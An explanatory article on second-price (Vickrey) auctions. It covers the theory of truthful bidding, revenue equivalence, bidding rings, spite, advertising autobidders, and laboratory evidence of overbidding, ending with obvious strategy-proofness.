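# The second-price auction: why it rewards truthful bidding, and how limited information and timing undermine it

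## What a second-price auction is and what problem it solves

A second-price auction is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If three people bid $100, $70 and $50 for a concert ticket, the $100 bidder gets the ticket and pays $70. Economists also call this a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who analyzed bidders' incentives under this rule in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Under certain conditions, no bidder can do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. This is a large part of why economists study second-price auctions much more often than sellers hold them.

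A bidder's value is the price at which they would not care whether they bought the item or went without it. A truthful bid equals this value. The winner's surplus is their value minus the price they pay, so someone who values the ticket at $100 and gets it for $70 has a surplus of $30. Losing bidders pay nothing and have a surplus of zero.

The simplest theory assumes private values, meaning values that would not change if a bidder learned what the others know or bid. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where what the dinner is worth to you does not depend on what it is worth to anyone else. Drilling rights don't fit this assumption, because you could learn something about how much oil there is from a rival's geological survey.

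Sellers often set a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept. In a second-price auction, the reserve works like one more bid. If only one bidder offers more than the reserve, that bidder wins and pays the reserve.

### The four standard auctions

Auction theory grew up around four ways of selling a single item:

- In an ascending auction (or English auction) the price rises until only one bidder is left, who wins at that price. Art and antiques usually sell this way.
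- In a descending auction (or Dutch auction) the price starts higher than anyone would pay and falls until somebody accepts it. The flower auction at Aalsmeer in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day like this, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020).
- In a first-price auction each bidder hands in one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Governments award public contracts and mining leases by this method.
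- In a second-price auction the bids are sealed in the same way, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. Dealers who sell stamps by mail are the classic users.

With private values, the four auction formats reduce to two. In a descending auction, a bidder decides only the price at which to call out, and learns nothing beforehand that could help, since the first call ends the sale. The bidder could just as well submit that price as a sealed bid. The descending auction is therefore strategically the same as the first-price auction, and Klemperer (2004) points out in *A Survey of Auction Theory* that this holds whatever the bidders know about the item.

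The ascending auction pairs with the second-price auction, though more loosely. A bidder with a private value should stay in until the price reaches that value and then stop. If the two highest values are $100 and $70, the bidding therefore ends at about $70, which is what the winner would have paid in a second-price auction. But bidders in an ascending auction can see one another drop out, and when values are not private that is useful information, which a sealed bid cannot take into account. Klemperer limits the equivalence to private values or to auctions with just two bidders. (With two, the first departure ends the auction, so nobody is left to learn from it.)

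### The guessing problem in a first-price auction

The two pairs differ in how much a bidder needs to know about the other bidders. A strategy is weakly dominant if it is never worse than any other, whatever rivals do, and sometimes better, so a bidder who has one can ignore the competition. Krishna's *Auction Theory* (2009) states the textbook result that bidding one's value is weakly dominant in a second-price auction. Roughly, a lower bid can lose you a bargain but cannot reduce the price you pay if you win.

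First-price auctions have no dominant strategy. A truthful bid earns zero surplus whether it wins or loses, so bidders shade their bids, which means they bid below their value. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* describes a bidder who would pay at most $100 for a ticket. If the best rival bid is $70, the ideal bid is $70.01, for a surplus of $29.99. But the bids are sealed, so the bidder can't see the rival's bid. Lowering the bid increases the gain from winning but reduces the chance of winning. The right balance depends on what the rivals bid, and they are making the same calculation.

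Vickrey posed this problem first for the descending auction and then for sealed bids. He remarked that the general theory of games had "an embarrassingly rich set of answers" to it. For bidders who do not collude or signal to each other, he settled on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each bidder, from which no bidder gains by changing theirs alone. This is a weaker solution than a dominant strategy, because an equilibrium bid is a best reply to rivals who also play the equilibrium but may be a poor reply to rivals who do anything else.

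He could solve only simple cases, and the simplest has become the standard example. There are N bidders. Each draws a value at random from the same range, with every amount in the range equally likely (a uniform distribution). Bidders know their own value and the range, but not what anyone else drew, and they care only about their average gain, not about risk. In the unique equilibrium every bidder bids

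(N−1)/N × value.

Each bidder bids half of their value when there are two bidders and four-fifths when there are five. So someone who values the item at $80 bids $40 against one rival and $64 against four, because a low bid is more likely to lose when there are more rivals.

The two-bidder case is easy to check by hand. If values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and your rival bids half of theirs, the rival's bids are spread evenly between $0 and $50. Suppose your value is $80. A bid of $40 wins 80 percent of the time and leaves you a surplus of $40 when it does, for an average of $32. A bid of $30 wins 60 percent of the time with a surplus of $50, and a bid of $50 always wins with a surplus of $30, so both average $30. No bid does better than $40, which is half of your value, and the same reasoning applies to your rival.

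With N bidders, if all N−1 rivals follow the formula, the chance that a bid b beats them all is proportional to b^(N−1), up to the highest bid the rivals could make. A bidder with value v therefore chooses b to maximise (v − b) × b^(N−1). Setting the derivative to zero gives (N−1)(v − b) = b, so b = (N−1)v/N.

Choosing the right bid in a first-price auction requires a good deal of knowledge. Suppose the bidder with the $80 value faces four rivals but believes there is only one, and so bids $40 instead of $64. The rivals bid four-fifths of their values, so a $40 bid wins only if all four values are under $50. The chance of winning drops from about 41 percent to about 6 percent, and the average surplus drops from about $6.55 to $2.50. In a second-price auction, the mistake would have cost the bidder nothing, because $80 is the right bid against any number of rivals.

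Sparing bidders the need to guess was much of the appeal for Vickrey. He had started from the ascending auction, where bidders also have no need to guess, and looked for a sealed-bid procedure that would reproduce it. He proposed giving the item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Bidders could then appraise the item for themselves instead of researching the market and one another, with "a considerable saving in mental strain" and perhaps in money. He thought the saving might also attract more bidders, which would benefit the seller. Charging the third-highest bid does not work, because bidders would want to bid somewhat above their value, by an amount that depends on what the others do, and would have to guess again.

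### Why the seller need not lose

A second-price auction doesn't necessarily earn the seller less than a first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid. Suppose the two highest bids in a second-price auction are $100 and $70, so the winner pays $70. Under first-price rules, the same bidder would have bid less than $100. The first-price auction earns the seller more only if the highest of these reduced bids is, on average, more than the second-highest truthful bid.

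When bidders' values are uniformly distributed between $0 and $100, first-price and second-price auctions have the same average price. The highest of N values averages N/(N+1) of $100. In a first-price auction, the bidder with the highest value bids (N−1)/N of it, so the average price is (N−1)/(N+1) of $100. In a second-price auction, the price is the second-highest value, which also averages (N−1)/(N+1) of $100. Under either rule, the seller receives about $33 on average with two bidders and about $67 with five.

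The two formats also match for each individual bidder. When someone with a value of $80 wins a second-price auction against one rival, the rival's value could be anything from $0 to $80, so the price averages $40. The same person would bid $40 in a first-price auction. In equilibrium, first-price bidders shade their bids down to what they expect the strongest rival's value to be, assuming their own value is the highest.

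Two decades later Roger Myerson, and separately John Riley and William Samuelson, showed that the result does not depend on the uniform distribution. Their revenue equivalence theorem assumes that bidders are indifferent to risk and draw their private values independently from the same continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, any two auctions bring in the same average revenue if the item always goes to the bidder with the highest value and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects no surplus. All four standard auctions meet both conditions.

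Klemperer's proof starts with a bidder whose value is one cent higher than yours. That bidder could copy your strategy, win as often and pay as much as you do, and gain one cent more from each win. So expected surplus must rise with value at a rate equal to the probability of winning. If two auctions give each bidder the same chance of winning, and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects zero surplus in both, then each bidder's expected surplus is the same in both auctions, and so is their expected payment.

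The two auctions bring the seller the same revenue on average, but single sales can differ a lot. If the two bidders' values are $80 and $30, the seller receives $40 in a first-price auction and $30 in a second-price auction. If the values are $80 and $70, the seller receives $40 and $70. Vickrey calculated that the variance of the price is 2N/(N−1) times as large under the second-price rule, where N is the number of bidders. This is four times as large with two bidders and two and a half times as large with five, so a seller who dislikes risk has a reason to prefer first-price rules.

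Risk-averse bidders bid closer to their value in a first-price auction than risk-neutral bidders do, because a slightly higher bid works like insurance against losing. In a second-price auction, their best bid is still their value. Klemperer therefore concludes that a seller facing such bidders earns more from the first-price format. Early laboratory experiments with private values, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reviewed, did not find equal revenue across auction formats either.

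The result also fails when the bidders differ, and either rule can then be better for the seller. Vickrey worked through a case in which one bidder's value is drawn uniformly between $0 and $100 and the other's is a fixed amount that both know. The first-price rule is better for the seller if the fixed amount is above roughly $43, and worse if it is below. It can also give the item to the bidder who values it less, which the second-price rule never does when both bid truthfully. Vickrey thought such a lopsided market would be rare. He also suspected, extrapolating "rather rashly from a single example", that a switch to second-price rules would take away well-informed bidders' advantage and help ignorant bidders, whose ignorance would no longer matter.

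A reserve price raises revenue more than the choice between the two rules does. In the uniform case, for a seller who has no use for the unsold item, Klemperer puts the best reserve at half the top value, or $50, however many bidders there are. With two bidders, that reserve raises average revenue from about $33 to about $42, but a quarter of the time both values fall below $50 and the item goes unsold.

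### Second-price sales before 1961

Stamp dealers were running second-price auctions before Vickrey was born, though economists long believed he had invented them. He did think of the idea independently, and his paper mentions no earlier use. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, discovered the stamp auctions after finding a website that sold Civil War memorabilia by second-price auction and asking the auctioneer where he had got the rule.

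The practice grew out of a service for collectors who could not attend in person. In 1878 the New York dealer William P. Brown offered to have agents bid for them at his ascending auction, free of charge. If two absent collectors sent in limits of 20 and 25 cents for the same lot, the bidding would open at 21 cents, and the 25-cent collector would get the lot at that price unless someone in the room bid higher. Without bidders in the room, this is a second-price auction. The earliest one Lucking-Reiley found was a mail auction that Wainwright & Lewis of Northampton, Massachusetts, held in 1893. The firm promised to sell each lot at 1 to 10 cents above the second-highest bid. Brown adopted the rule in 1897 and told his customers that if he received offers of $1.60, $2 and $10, the $10 bidder would get the lot for $2.10. From the 1930s on, most mail sales of stamps worked this way, and several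 hundred firms had used the method by the time Vickrey published. The maximum bids that people now leave on auction sites such as eBay follow the same principle.

In January 1797, Johann Wolfgang von Goethe offered his epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* to the Berlin publisher Vieweg. Goethe gave an intermediary, Counsel Böttiger, a sealed note stating his price, and invited Vieweg to make an offer. If Vieweg offered less than the price in the note, the negotiation would end and the note would stay sealed. If he offered more, he would pay only the price in the note. Moldovanu and Tietzel (1998), in *Goethe's Second-Price Auction*, class this as a second-price auction with one bidder, because the secret reserve price takes the place of a rival's bid.

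Goethe never explained why he sold the work this way. Moldovanu and Tietzel argue that he wanted to find out what it was worth to a publisher, at a time when publishers kept their sales figures from authors. Naming his price would have earned him just as much, but he would have learned very little from Vieweg's yes or no. Under the sealed-note scheme, Vieweg's best offer was his true valuation. Böttiger ruined the plan by telling Vieweg in a letter that he could not bid less than 200 Friedrichs d'or, which were worth exactly the 1,000 talers in the note, and Vieweg offered that amount.

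Vickrey contributed the theory. He derived the equilibrium of the first-price auction and showed that first-price and second-price auctions raise the same revenue on average, and that the second-price rule is the sealed-bid counterpart of the ascending auction. This work was a major reason he received a share of the 1996 Nobel prize in economics, though Lucking-Reiley notes that Vickrey insisted the paper was one of his lesser contributions.

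## The argument for truthful bidding, condition by condition

Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding is only a few sentences long. Each bidder has a value v for the item, and the only rival bid that can affect them is the highest, r. (If the reserve price is higher than every rival bid, r is the reserve.) The bidder doesn't know r, so the proof compares bidding v with bidding any other amount, for every possible r.

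If r is less than v, a truthful bid wins and earns a surplus of v − r. If r is more than v, a truthful bid loses and earns nothing.

Suppose the bidder bids less than v instead. If r is below the reduced bid, the bidder still wins and pays r. If r is above v, the bidder loses either way. But if r is between the reduced bid and v, the bidder loses an item they could have bought for less than it is worth to them, and forgoes a gain of v − r.

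Now suppose the bidder bids more than v. Nothing changes if r is below v or above the raised bid. If r falls in between, the bidder wins but pays r for an item worth v to them, so they lose r − v.

Here are the results for a bidder with a value of $80:

| Highest rival bid | Surplus from bidding $60 | Surplus from bidding $80 | Surplus from bidding $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
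| $70 | $0 (loses) | $10 | $10 |
| $90 | $0 (loses) | $0 (loses) | −$10 |
| $110 | $0 (loses) | $0 (loses) | $0 (loses) |

In every row, the $80 entry is at least as high as the others. This also holds when bids tie. If r is exactly $80, winning and losing are both worth zero to the bidder, and a $60 bid that ties with a rival's $60 might lose an item that an $80 bid would have won.

*Solutions to Problem Set 2* (Osborne, 2018) splits the proof into two cases. If r is at least v, no bid can earn more than zero, and a bid of v earns zero. If r is less than v, the best a bidder can do is win and pay r, and a bid of v does that. Weak dominance also requires truthful bidding to be sometimes strictly better than each alternative. It is, because for any other bid, r could fall between that bid and v.

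The proof contains no probabilities. It doesn't matter how many rivals there are, how they chose their bids, or whether they chose them sensibly.

Small mistakes cost little, though. Suppose the $80 bidder has one rival, who bids truthfully and whose value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Truthful bidding earns $32 on average. Bidding $75 does worse only when the rival bids between $75 and $80. This happens 5 percent of the time and costs an average of $2.50, so the expected loss is about 12 cents. Bidding $60 reduces the average gain by $2. The expected loss grows with the square of the error, and it is the same for overbidding by the same amount, as long as the bid is no more than $100.

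### Why the second price and not the third

In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines whether they win, but not the price they pay if they do. It is as if the seller had written down a hidden price and the bidder had to say in advance the highest price they would accept. The sensible answer is v. Ausubel and Milgrom give much the same explanation in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, where they argue that only a truthful bid is sure to win exactly when the bidder is willing to pay the price.

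Truthful bidding depends on more than the winner's bid not affecting the price, although that is sometimes given as the whole explanation. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid, the winner's bid doesn't affect the price either, yet Vickrey showed that bidders should bid above their value. Suppose your value is $80 and your two rivals bid $90 and $50. If you bid $80, you lose. If you bid $95, you win, pay $50, and gain $30. But if the rivals had bid $90 and $85, a bid of $95 would have won at a price of $85 and cost you $5. Vickrey called this a "Pyrrhic victory", and bidders have to weigh the risk of it against the chance of a bargain.

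The second-price rule also sets the price equal to the bid you had to beat, which the third-price rule does not. If you lose with a truthful bid, you could only have won by paying more than your value, so you have no reason to regret your bid. Under the third-price rule, you have to beat the highest rival bid but pay the second-highest, so a truthful bidder can lose an item that would have cost them less than it was worth to them.

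When values are drawn uniformly, revenue equivalence can be used to calculate how much people overbid in a third-price auction. In a second-price auction with five bidders, a winner with value v pays the highest rival's value, which averages 4/5 of v. In a third-price auction, the winner pays the bid of the second-highest rival, whose value averages only 3/5 of v. For the two auctions to bring in the same amount on average, everyone in the third-price auction must bid 4/3 of their value, so someone with a value of $80 bids about $107. With N bidders, the multiple is (N−1)/(N−2). With three bidders it is two, so the same person bids $160.

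### Other equilibria

Truthful bidding is weakly dominant, but it isn't the only Nash equilibrium of the second-price auction. Suppose three bidders have private values between $0 and $100. The first always bids $100, whatever their value, and the other two always bid zero. If their values are $20, $90 and $70, in that order, the first bidder wins and pays nothing, which they can't improve on. The $90 bidder could win only by bidding more than $100, and would then pay $100 and lose $10. So nobody gains by changing their bid alone, even though the item goes to the person who values it least and the seller earns nothing.

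*All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (Blume and Heidhues, 2004) works out every equilibrium for one item and three or more bidders. *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2006) extends this to several identical items. Besides the kind above, some equilibria have a threshold, say $50. Bidders with higher values bid truthfully, and those with lower values bid zero, except for one designated bidder, who bids $50. Blume and colleagues point out that in every equilibrium except the truthful one, somebody has a chance of winning at a price of zero, and they call these equilibria collusive in that sense. No bidder in these equilibria would regret their bid, even after learning everyone's value.

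Bidders seem unlikely to settle on one of these equilibria without an agreement. The $90 bidder gains nothing by bidding zero. If they bid $90, they still lose, but the winner pays $90 for an item the winner values at $20. The habitual $100 bidder can count on avoiding such a loss only if the others keep bidding zero, which gains them nothing.

Any positive reserve price removes these equilibria. With a reserve of $10, the bidder who always bid $100 would have to pay $10 even when the item was worth $5 to them, so they stay out when their value is below $10. The others now have a chance of getting the item for $10, so they bid whenever it is worth more than that to them. The first bidder might then have to pay a price set by one of those bids, and so can lose money by overbidding. Blume and colleagues describe this as contagion, and it ends with everyone whose value is above the reserve bidding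 truthfully.

### What bidders save, and the extension to many items

Because truthful bidding is dominant, bidders also don't have to study one another. Vickrey expected this to save more effort in some markets than in others. Wholesalers who will all resell in the same retail market learn roughly what their rivals think an item is worth just by appraising it themselves. The saving is greater when bidders want the item for different purposes or would resell it in different areas, because they would otherwise have to assess their rivals' valuations separately. He added that when some bidders study their rivals more thoroughly than others do, the item is more likely to go to someone other than the bidder who values it most. Ausubel and Milgrom regard money spent on studying rivals as pure waste for society, since that information isn't needed to identify who values the item most.

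The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG) extends the second-price auction to many items. Each bidder reports a value for every package they might want, and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays the value that the others lose because that winner takes part. If you win two of several identical items and your competitors' highest rejected bids are $12 and $11, you pay $23. Your surplus is your own value for what you get, plus the others' reported value for what they get, minus an amount that your report can't change. If you report truthfully, the auctioneer maximises the sum of the first two terms, so you can't do better by lying.

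### The conditions

The proof for a single item takes several things for granted:

1. **The bidder knows the value.** Someone who is unsure of v can't tell whether a bid is above or below it.
2. **The value does not depend on what others know.** The proof holds v fixed while r varies. If a low r could mean that better-informed rivals had found a fault in the item, v would have to fall with it.
3. **Everyone bids once, simultaneously, and every bid arrives.** If rivals could see a bid and respond, r would depend on that bid. And a bid of v that arrives late earns nothing, however low r is.
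4. **Nothing outside this auction depends on the bid.** The proof counts v − r as everything the bidder has at stake. This is wrong if a similar item comes up for sale tomorrow, and Vickrey found that bidders then shade their first bid.
5. **The price comes from a genuine rival bid.** A seller who could read the bids and slip in a false one just below the highest would turn the auction into something close to a first-price auction. Vickrey suggested having a trustworthy third party hold the bids.
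6. **The bidder cares only about their own surplus, and can pay.** If they also want a rival to do badly, or have less money than v, the figures in the table are no longer what matters to them.

Vickrey added one more condition, that bidders don't collude. The proof holds without it for a bidder acting alone, who still faces some r and does best to bid v whatever the others have agreed among themselves. But bidders who act together can change r, and they can pay one another for doing so.

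### Bidding rings

A ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete. Suppose the values are $100, $70 and $50, and the first two bidders form a ring. The $70 bidder stays out, the price drops from $70 to $50, and the ring has $20 to share. If the $100 bidder had teamed up with the $50 bidder, the price would have stayed at $70. A ring gains only when it includes the two bidders with the highest values. In the model in Graham and Marshall's *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (1987), each member's expected gain therefore rises with every bidder who joins, so the best ring for its members includes everybody.

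Truthful bidding helps to hold a ring together. The $100 member still bids $100, so if the $70 member breaks the agreement and bids, they lose to the same $100 bid they would have faced without a ring. Under first-price rules, the ring saves money only if its strongest member bids low, say $50, and then the $70 member can secretly bid $51 and take the item. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, proved that a ring that can recommend bids but can't control them can eliminate all competition among its members in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction. Lopomo, Marx and Sun (2011), in *Bidder collusion at first-price auctions*, found that in simple settings such a ring gains nothing under first-price rules.

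The ring still has to find out which member has the highest value, and every member has a reason to exaggerate or understate. Graham and Marshall's solution is a second-price auction inside the ring:

1. A neutral organiser pays every member a fixed sum.
2. Each member privately reports a value to the organiser.
3. The member with the highest report bids that amount at the real auction, and the rest bid zero or stay away.
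4. If that member wins, they pay the seller's price. If the second-highest report in the ring was above that price, they also pay the organiser the difference.

In the example, the $100 member pays the seller $50 and the organiser $20. The $70 total is what they would have paid without a ring, so the original proof applies and truthful reporting is their best choice. The members share the gain through the fixed payments, which the organiser sets to break even on average.

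Graham and Marshall also interviewed auctioneers and regular ring members, mostly about ascending auctions. Real rings tend to hold their private auction (the "knockout") after the main sale and to split the gain equally. A retired auctioneer said that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring. This is one man's recollection, but it fits with the fact that rings need little organisation. Strangers at a local estate sale can form one by chatting about which items interest them and agreeing not to compete.

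Sellers respond by raising the reserve price. If every bidder is in the ring, any sale will be at the reserve. When values are spread evenly up to $100 and the seller has no use for the unsold item, the best reserve is $50 if bidders compete, about $58 against a ring of two with no outside bidders, and about $70 against such a ring of five. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, a later paper by Marshall and Marx, showed that the rules for registering bidders and for revealing information during the sale can block some kinds of collusion or unintentionally make them easier.

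VCG auctions are also vulnerable to collusion, even by bidders who would otherwise lose. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder will pay $2 billion for a pair of radio spectrum licences but nothing for just one. Two others value a single licence at $0.5 billion each, so they lose if everyone bids truthfully. If they both bid $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing. A winner pays only for the reported value that the other bidders lose because it took part. Here they lose none, because they get $2 billion of reported value from the licences whether or not that winner takes part. A single company bidding under two names could do the same.

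### Budgets and spite

A budget limit does little to weaken the argument for truthful bidding in a second-price auction for one item. Someone who values the item at $80 but has only $60 should bid $60, for the same reasons that a richer bidder with the same value should bid $80. They still don't need to know anything about their rivals. But the item may go to someone who values it less and has more money.

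With several items, a budget can leave a bidder with no dominant strategy. Ausubel and Milgrom consider a bidder, A, who values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion, but can't bid more than $1.2 billion for any package. B wants one licence and values it at $800 million. C also wants one, and will bid either $1.1 billion or nothing, depending on a deal elsewhere that A can't observe. If C bids nothing, A should try to win both licences. A's bid for the pair, at most $1.2 billion, must then exceed B's $800 million plus A's own bid for a single licence, so the single-licence bid must be under $400 million. If C bids $1.1 billion, A can profitably win only one licence, and must bid more than B's $800 million to get it. No single-licence bid is right in both cases. A would never have to pay more than $800 million, which is within the budget, but the problem arises because A can't report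 values above the budget.

Spite can also give bidders a reason not to bid truthfully. The second-highest bid sets the winner's price, so a bidder who expects to lose can hurt the winner by bidding higher. If you value the item at $50 and your rival bids their true value of $100, raising your bid from $50 to $90 cuts the rival's surplus from $50 to $10 and costs you nothing. But if the rival had bid $85, you would have won and lost $35, so a spiteful bidder has to guess what rivals will bid. In *Vicious strategies for Vickrey auctions*, Brandt and Weiß (2001) studied repeated second-price auctions with "antisocial" bidders, who want to reduce their competitors' profits as well as raise their own. They showed that such bidders need to depart from truthful bidding, and concluded that the format is unsuitable for them.

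A bidder need not be malicious to behave like this. In a closed market, as Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham point out in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, a competitor's loss today is likely to become your gain later. They assume that each bidder maximises a weighted combination of their own profit and their competitors' losses. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly up to $100, and each puts three-quarters of the weight on their own profit and a quarter on the other's loss. In equilibrium, someone with a value of $20 bids $36 and someone with a value of $80 bids $84. The low bidder overbids by more because they are less likely to win by accident. The average price rises from about $33 under truthful bidding to about $47. Brandt and colleagues also found that the equilibrium bid in a second-price auction does not depend on the number of bidders, and that any amount of spite makes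 the second-price auction earn more on average than the first-price auction, provided the bidders still care about their own profit. So when this condition fails, the seller benefits at the bidders' expense.

### Advertisers with return targets

Online advertising is where bidders most often have a goal other than surplus. Many advertisers want a minimum return, such as $1.60 of value for every dollar they spend. If they apply this minimum to each purchase separately, the argument for truthful bidding changes little. An advertiser who values an ad slot at $80 and requires that return will pay at most $50, and should bid $50 in a second-price auction. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies truthful auctions for a single item when both the value and the required return are private. If the rules involve no randomness, who wins and what they pay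 depend essentially only on this cap, the value divided by the required return. The paper also presents auctions of this kind that guarantee the seller at least half of what the best truthful auction of any kind could earn, provided no bidder demands more than $2 of value per dollar.

Advertisers more often set the target for a whole campaign and leave the bidding to software, called an autobidder, that tries to win as much value as possible while meeting the target on average. An autobidder can win more value by overbidding. Suppose two ad slots are worth $80 each to the advertiser, the highest rival bids are $50 and $100, and the target requires only that total value cover total spending. Truthful bids win only the first slot, for a surplus of $30. If the autobidder bids $104 on both, it wins both and spends $150 for $160 worth of advertising. The surplus drops to $10, but the value doubles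 and the campaign still meets its target, because the $30 surplus on the first slot covers the $20 loss on the second. This also breaks the condition that nothing outside the auction depends on the bid, since the right bid for each slot now depends on the price of the other.

It also makes bidders guess at rivals' bids again. If the rival bid on the first slot had been $70, the two slots would have cost $170 and missed the target. Autobidders typically deal with this by trial and error, bidding the same multiple of value on everything, raising the multiple when there is room under the target and lowering it when they overspend. But each one's bids set the others' prices, so each adjustment can force the others to adjust too. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that the result can be chaotic in the mathematical sense, with tiny differences in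 the starting bids growing until nobody can predict where the bids will be. Two autobidders competing for two items are enough if they adjust in large steps. When the adjustment is continuous, Anagnostides and colleagues get chaos by choosing the items and reserve prices so that the bids imitate a well-known chaotic electronic circuit. These proofs give little indication of how often real second-price auctions between autobidders become chaotic.

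The advertiser still has to give the software a target, and might gain by misreporting it. Alimohammadi and colleagues proposed a strict test for truthfulness: the worst equilibrium that could follow from reporting the true target must be at least as good for the advertiser as the best one that could follow from any false report. Second-price auctions fail this test. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, argue that it is too strict, since a cautious advertiser would compare only the worst cases and an optimist only the best. Second-price auctions pass both the cautious and the optimistic test, for any number of advertisers, if the software can choose each bid separately. If it has to bid the same multiple of value on everything, their proof covers only two advertisers.

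## Whether people and programs bid truthfully when the conditions hold

An experimenter can create nearly all of these conditions in a laboratory. They assign each subject a value for an imaginary item and pay the winner that value minus the price, in cash. Subjects then know what the item is worth to them, nothing a rival knows could change that value, and every bid arrives on time. The experimenter can't control whether subjects care about anything besides the money, or whether they see why a truthful bid is best.

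### Overbidding with sealed bids

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran second-price auctions with business and economics students at the University of Houston. In each round, five or ten people bid for one item, and each drew a new value between $0 and $28.30, with every amount equally likely. Bidders started the session with $10 to cover any losses. After each round they saw every bid alongside the bidder's value, so they had plenty of information to learn from.

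Even so, most bids were above the bidder's value. Kagel and Levin counted a bid as truthful if it was within 5 cents of that value. With five bidders, 67 percent of bids were above value, 27 percent were truthful and 6 percent were below. With ten bidders, 58 percent were above value and just under a third were truthful. Earlier experimenters had reported that bidders converge on truthful bids, but Kagel and Levin point out that those experiments didn't allow anyone to bid above their value.

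Subjects typically overbid by a small, roughly fixed amount, whether their value was high or low. The average overbid was about $1.08. It was $0.72 in a group that had been in auction experiments before and $1.38 in a group of newcomers, though these estimates depend a good deal on which bids are included.

If the other four bidders are truthful, adding $1.08 to your bid loses you only about 2 cents a round on average, compared with the 94 cents a truthful bidder can expect to earn. Other people's overbids cost you much more. If all five bidders add $1.08, the price rises by $1.08, which cuts the winner's average profit by almost a quarter.

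The subjects did respond to the auction rules. In first-price auctions with five bidders, 92 percent of bids were below value, and in third-price auctions, where the best strategy in theory is to overbid, 90 percent were above value. Kagel and Levin also had some subjects bid simultaneously in markets of five and ten bidders, with the same value in both. All ten subjects bid more in the larger market under first-price rules, but most changed their bids by no more than 5 cents on average under second-price rules, in line with the theory.

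### The same auction with a rising price

Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, had already compared sealed second-price auctions with ascending ones. Each subject knew their own value exactly, but subjects' values tended to be high or low together. EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction* describes the procedure. In the sealed auctions, the experimenter wrote all the bids on a blackboard after each round and worked out the winner's profit. In the ascending auctions, a clock raised the price in small steps. Bidders signalled to drop out and couldn't come back in, and everyone knew how many remained.

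Prices in the clock auction closely matched the theoretical prediction after a brief period of learning, but prices in the sealed-bid auction stayed above it. A truthful bidder does equally well in either format, so this difference can help test explanations of overbidding.

Kagel and Levin conclude that joy of winning can't explain the overbidding, unless people enjoy winning more when bids are sealed. If beating the others is worth a dollar to you, you would be right to bid a dollar above your assigned value. This would explain why the overbid was about the same at every value. But you should then also stay in an ascending auction until the price is a dollar above your value, and subjects stopped doing that after a few rounds.

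Spite has a different problem. Spiteful bidders should overbid most when their value is low, but Kagel and Levin found no such pattern.

Overbidding probably persists partly because it costs little. About a quarter of winners lost money, but with five bidders, any one person lost money in only about 5 percent of rounds. Only 2 of the 21 subjects ended their session with five or more exactly truthful bids in a row, and subjects showed no sign of switching to truthful bidding after a loss. But underbidding by a dollar is just as cheap as overbidding by a dollar, so low cost alone can't explain why over 90 percent of the errors were overbids. It also can't explain the difference between the sealed-bid and ascending formats, since planning to stay in an ascending auction until the price is a dollar above one's value costs no more than the equivalent sealed bid.

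The remaining explanation is misunderstanding, which Kagel and Levin favour. Subjects seem to think that a higher bid improves their chances at no real cost, because the winner pays someone else's bid. Most winners make money, which appears to confirm this. To see the error, you have to ask what you gain in only those cases where the higher bid wins and a truthful one would have lost, which people don't naturally do. A rising clock makes the question hard to miss, because once the price passes your value, you can see that winning would mean losing money, and you can still quit.

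### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned this difference into a formal definition. A strategy is obviously dominant if, for every deviation, the strategy's worst possible outcome is at least as good as the deviation's best possible outcome, from the first point where the two call for different actions. An auction is obviously strategy-proof if truthful bidding is obviously dominant for every bidder.

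Suppose an item is worth $10 to you and you are choosing between sealed bids of $10 and $11. The two choices diverge as soon as you submit the bid. At best, a bid of $11 wins at a very low price, say $2, for a surplus of $8, while at worst a bid of $10 loses and you get nothing. Because the best outcome from bidding $11 is better than the worst outcome from bidding $10, truthful bidding is not obviously dominant in a sealed second-price auction.

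This comparison may seem unfair, because if an $11 bid would have won at $2, a $10 bid would have won at $2 too. But to see that, you have to compare the two bids against the same rival bids, one case at a time, as in the proof of weak dominance. Economists call this contingent reasoning, and many people find it difficult.

Now suppose the price is rising on a clock and has reached $6. If you quit, you get nothing. If you stay in and plan to quit at $10, the worst you can get is also nothing, so quitting now can't be better. Once the price is above $10, quitting still gets you nothing, while staying gets you nothing at best and a loss at worst. You never have to work out what your rivals would have done. The ascending clock auction is therefore obviously strategy-proof.

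Li proved that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that someone incapable of contingent reasoning could recognise as dominant. Such a person understands that a bidder in a sealed-bid second-price auction either wins and pays no more than the bid, or loses and pays nothing. The same is true of a third-price auction, where bidders do better by overbidding, so this person can't tell the two auctions apart.

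Li also proved that every obviously strategy-proof auction for a single item is essentially a version of the clock auction. Li (2019), *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, corrects one corner case, for bidders who have more than one way of staying in.

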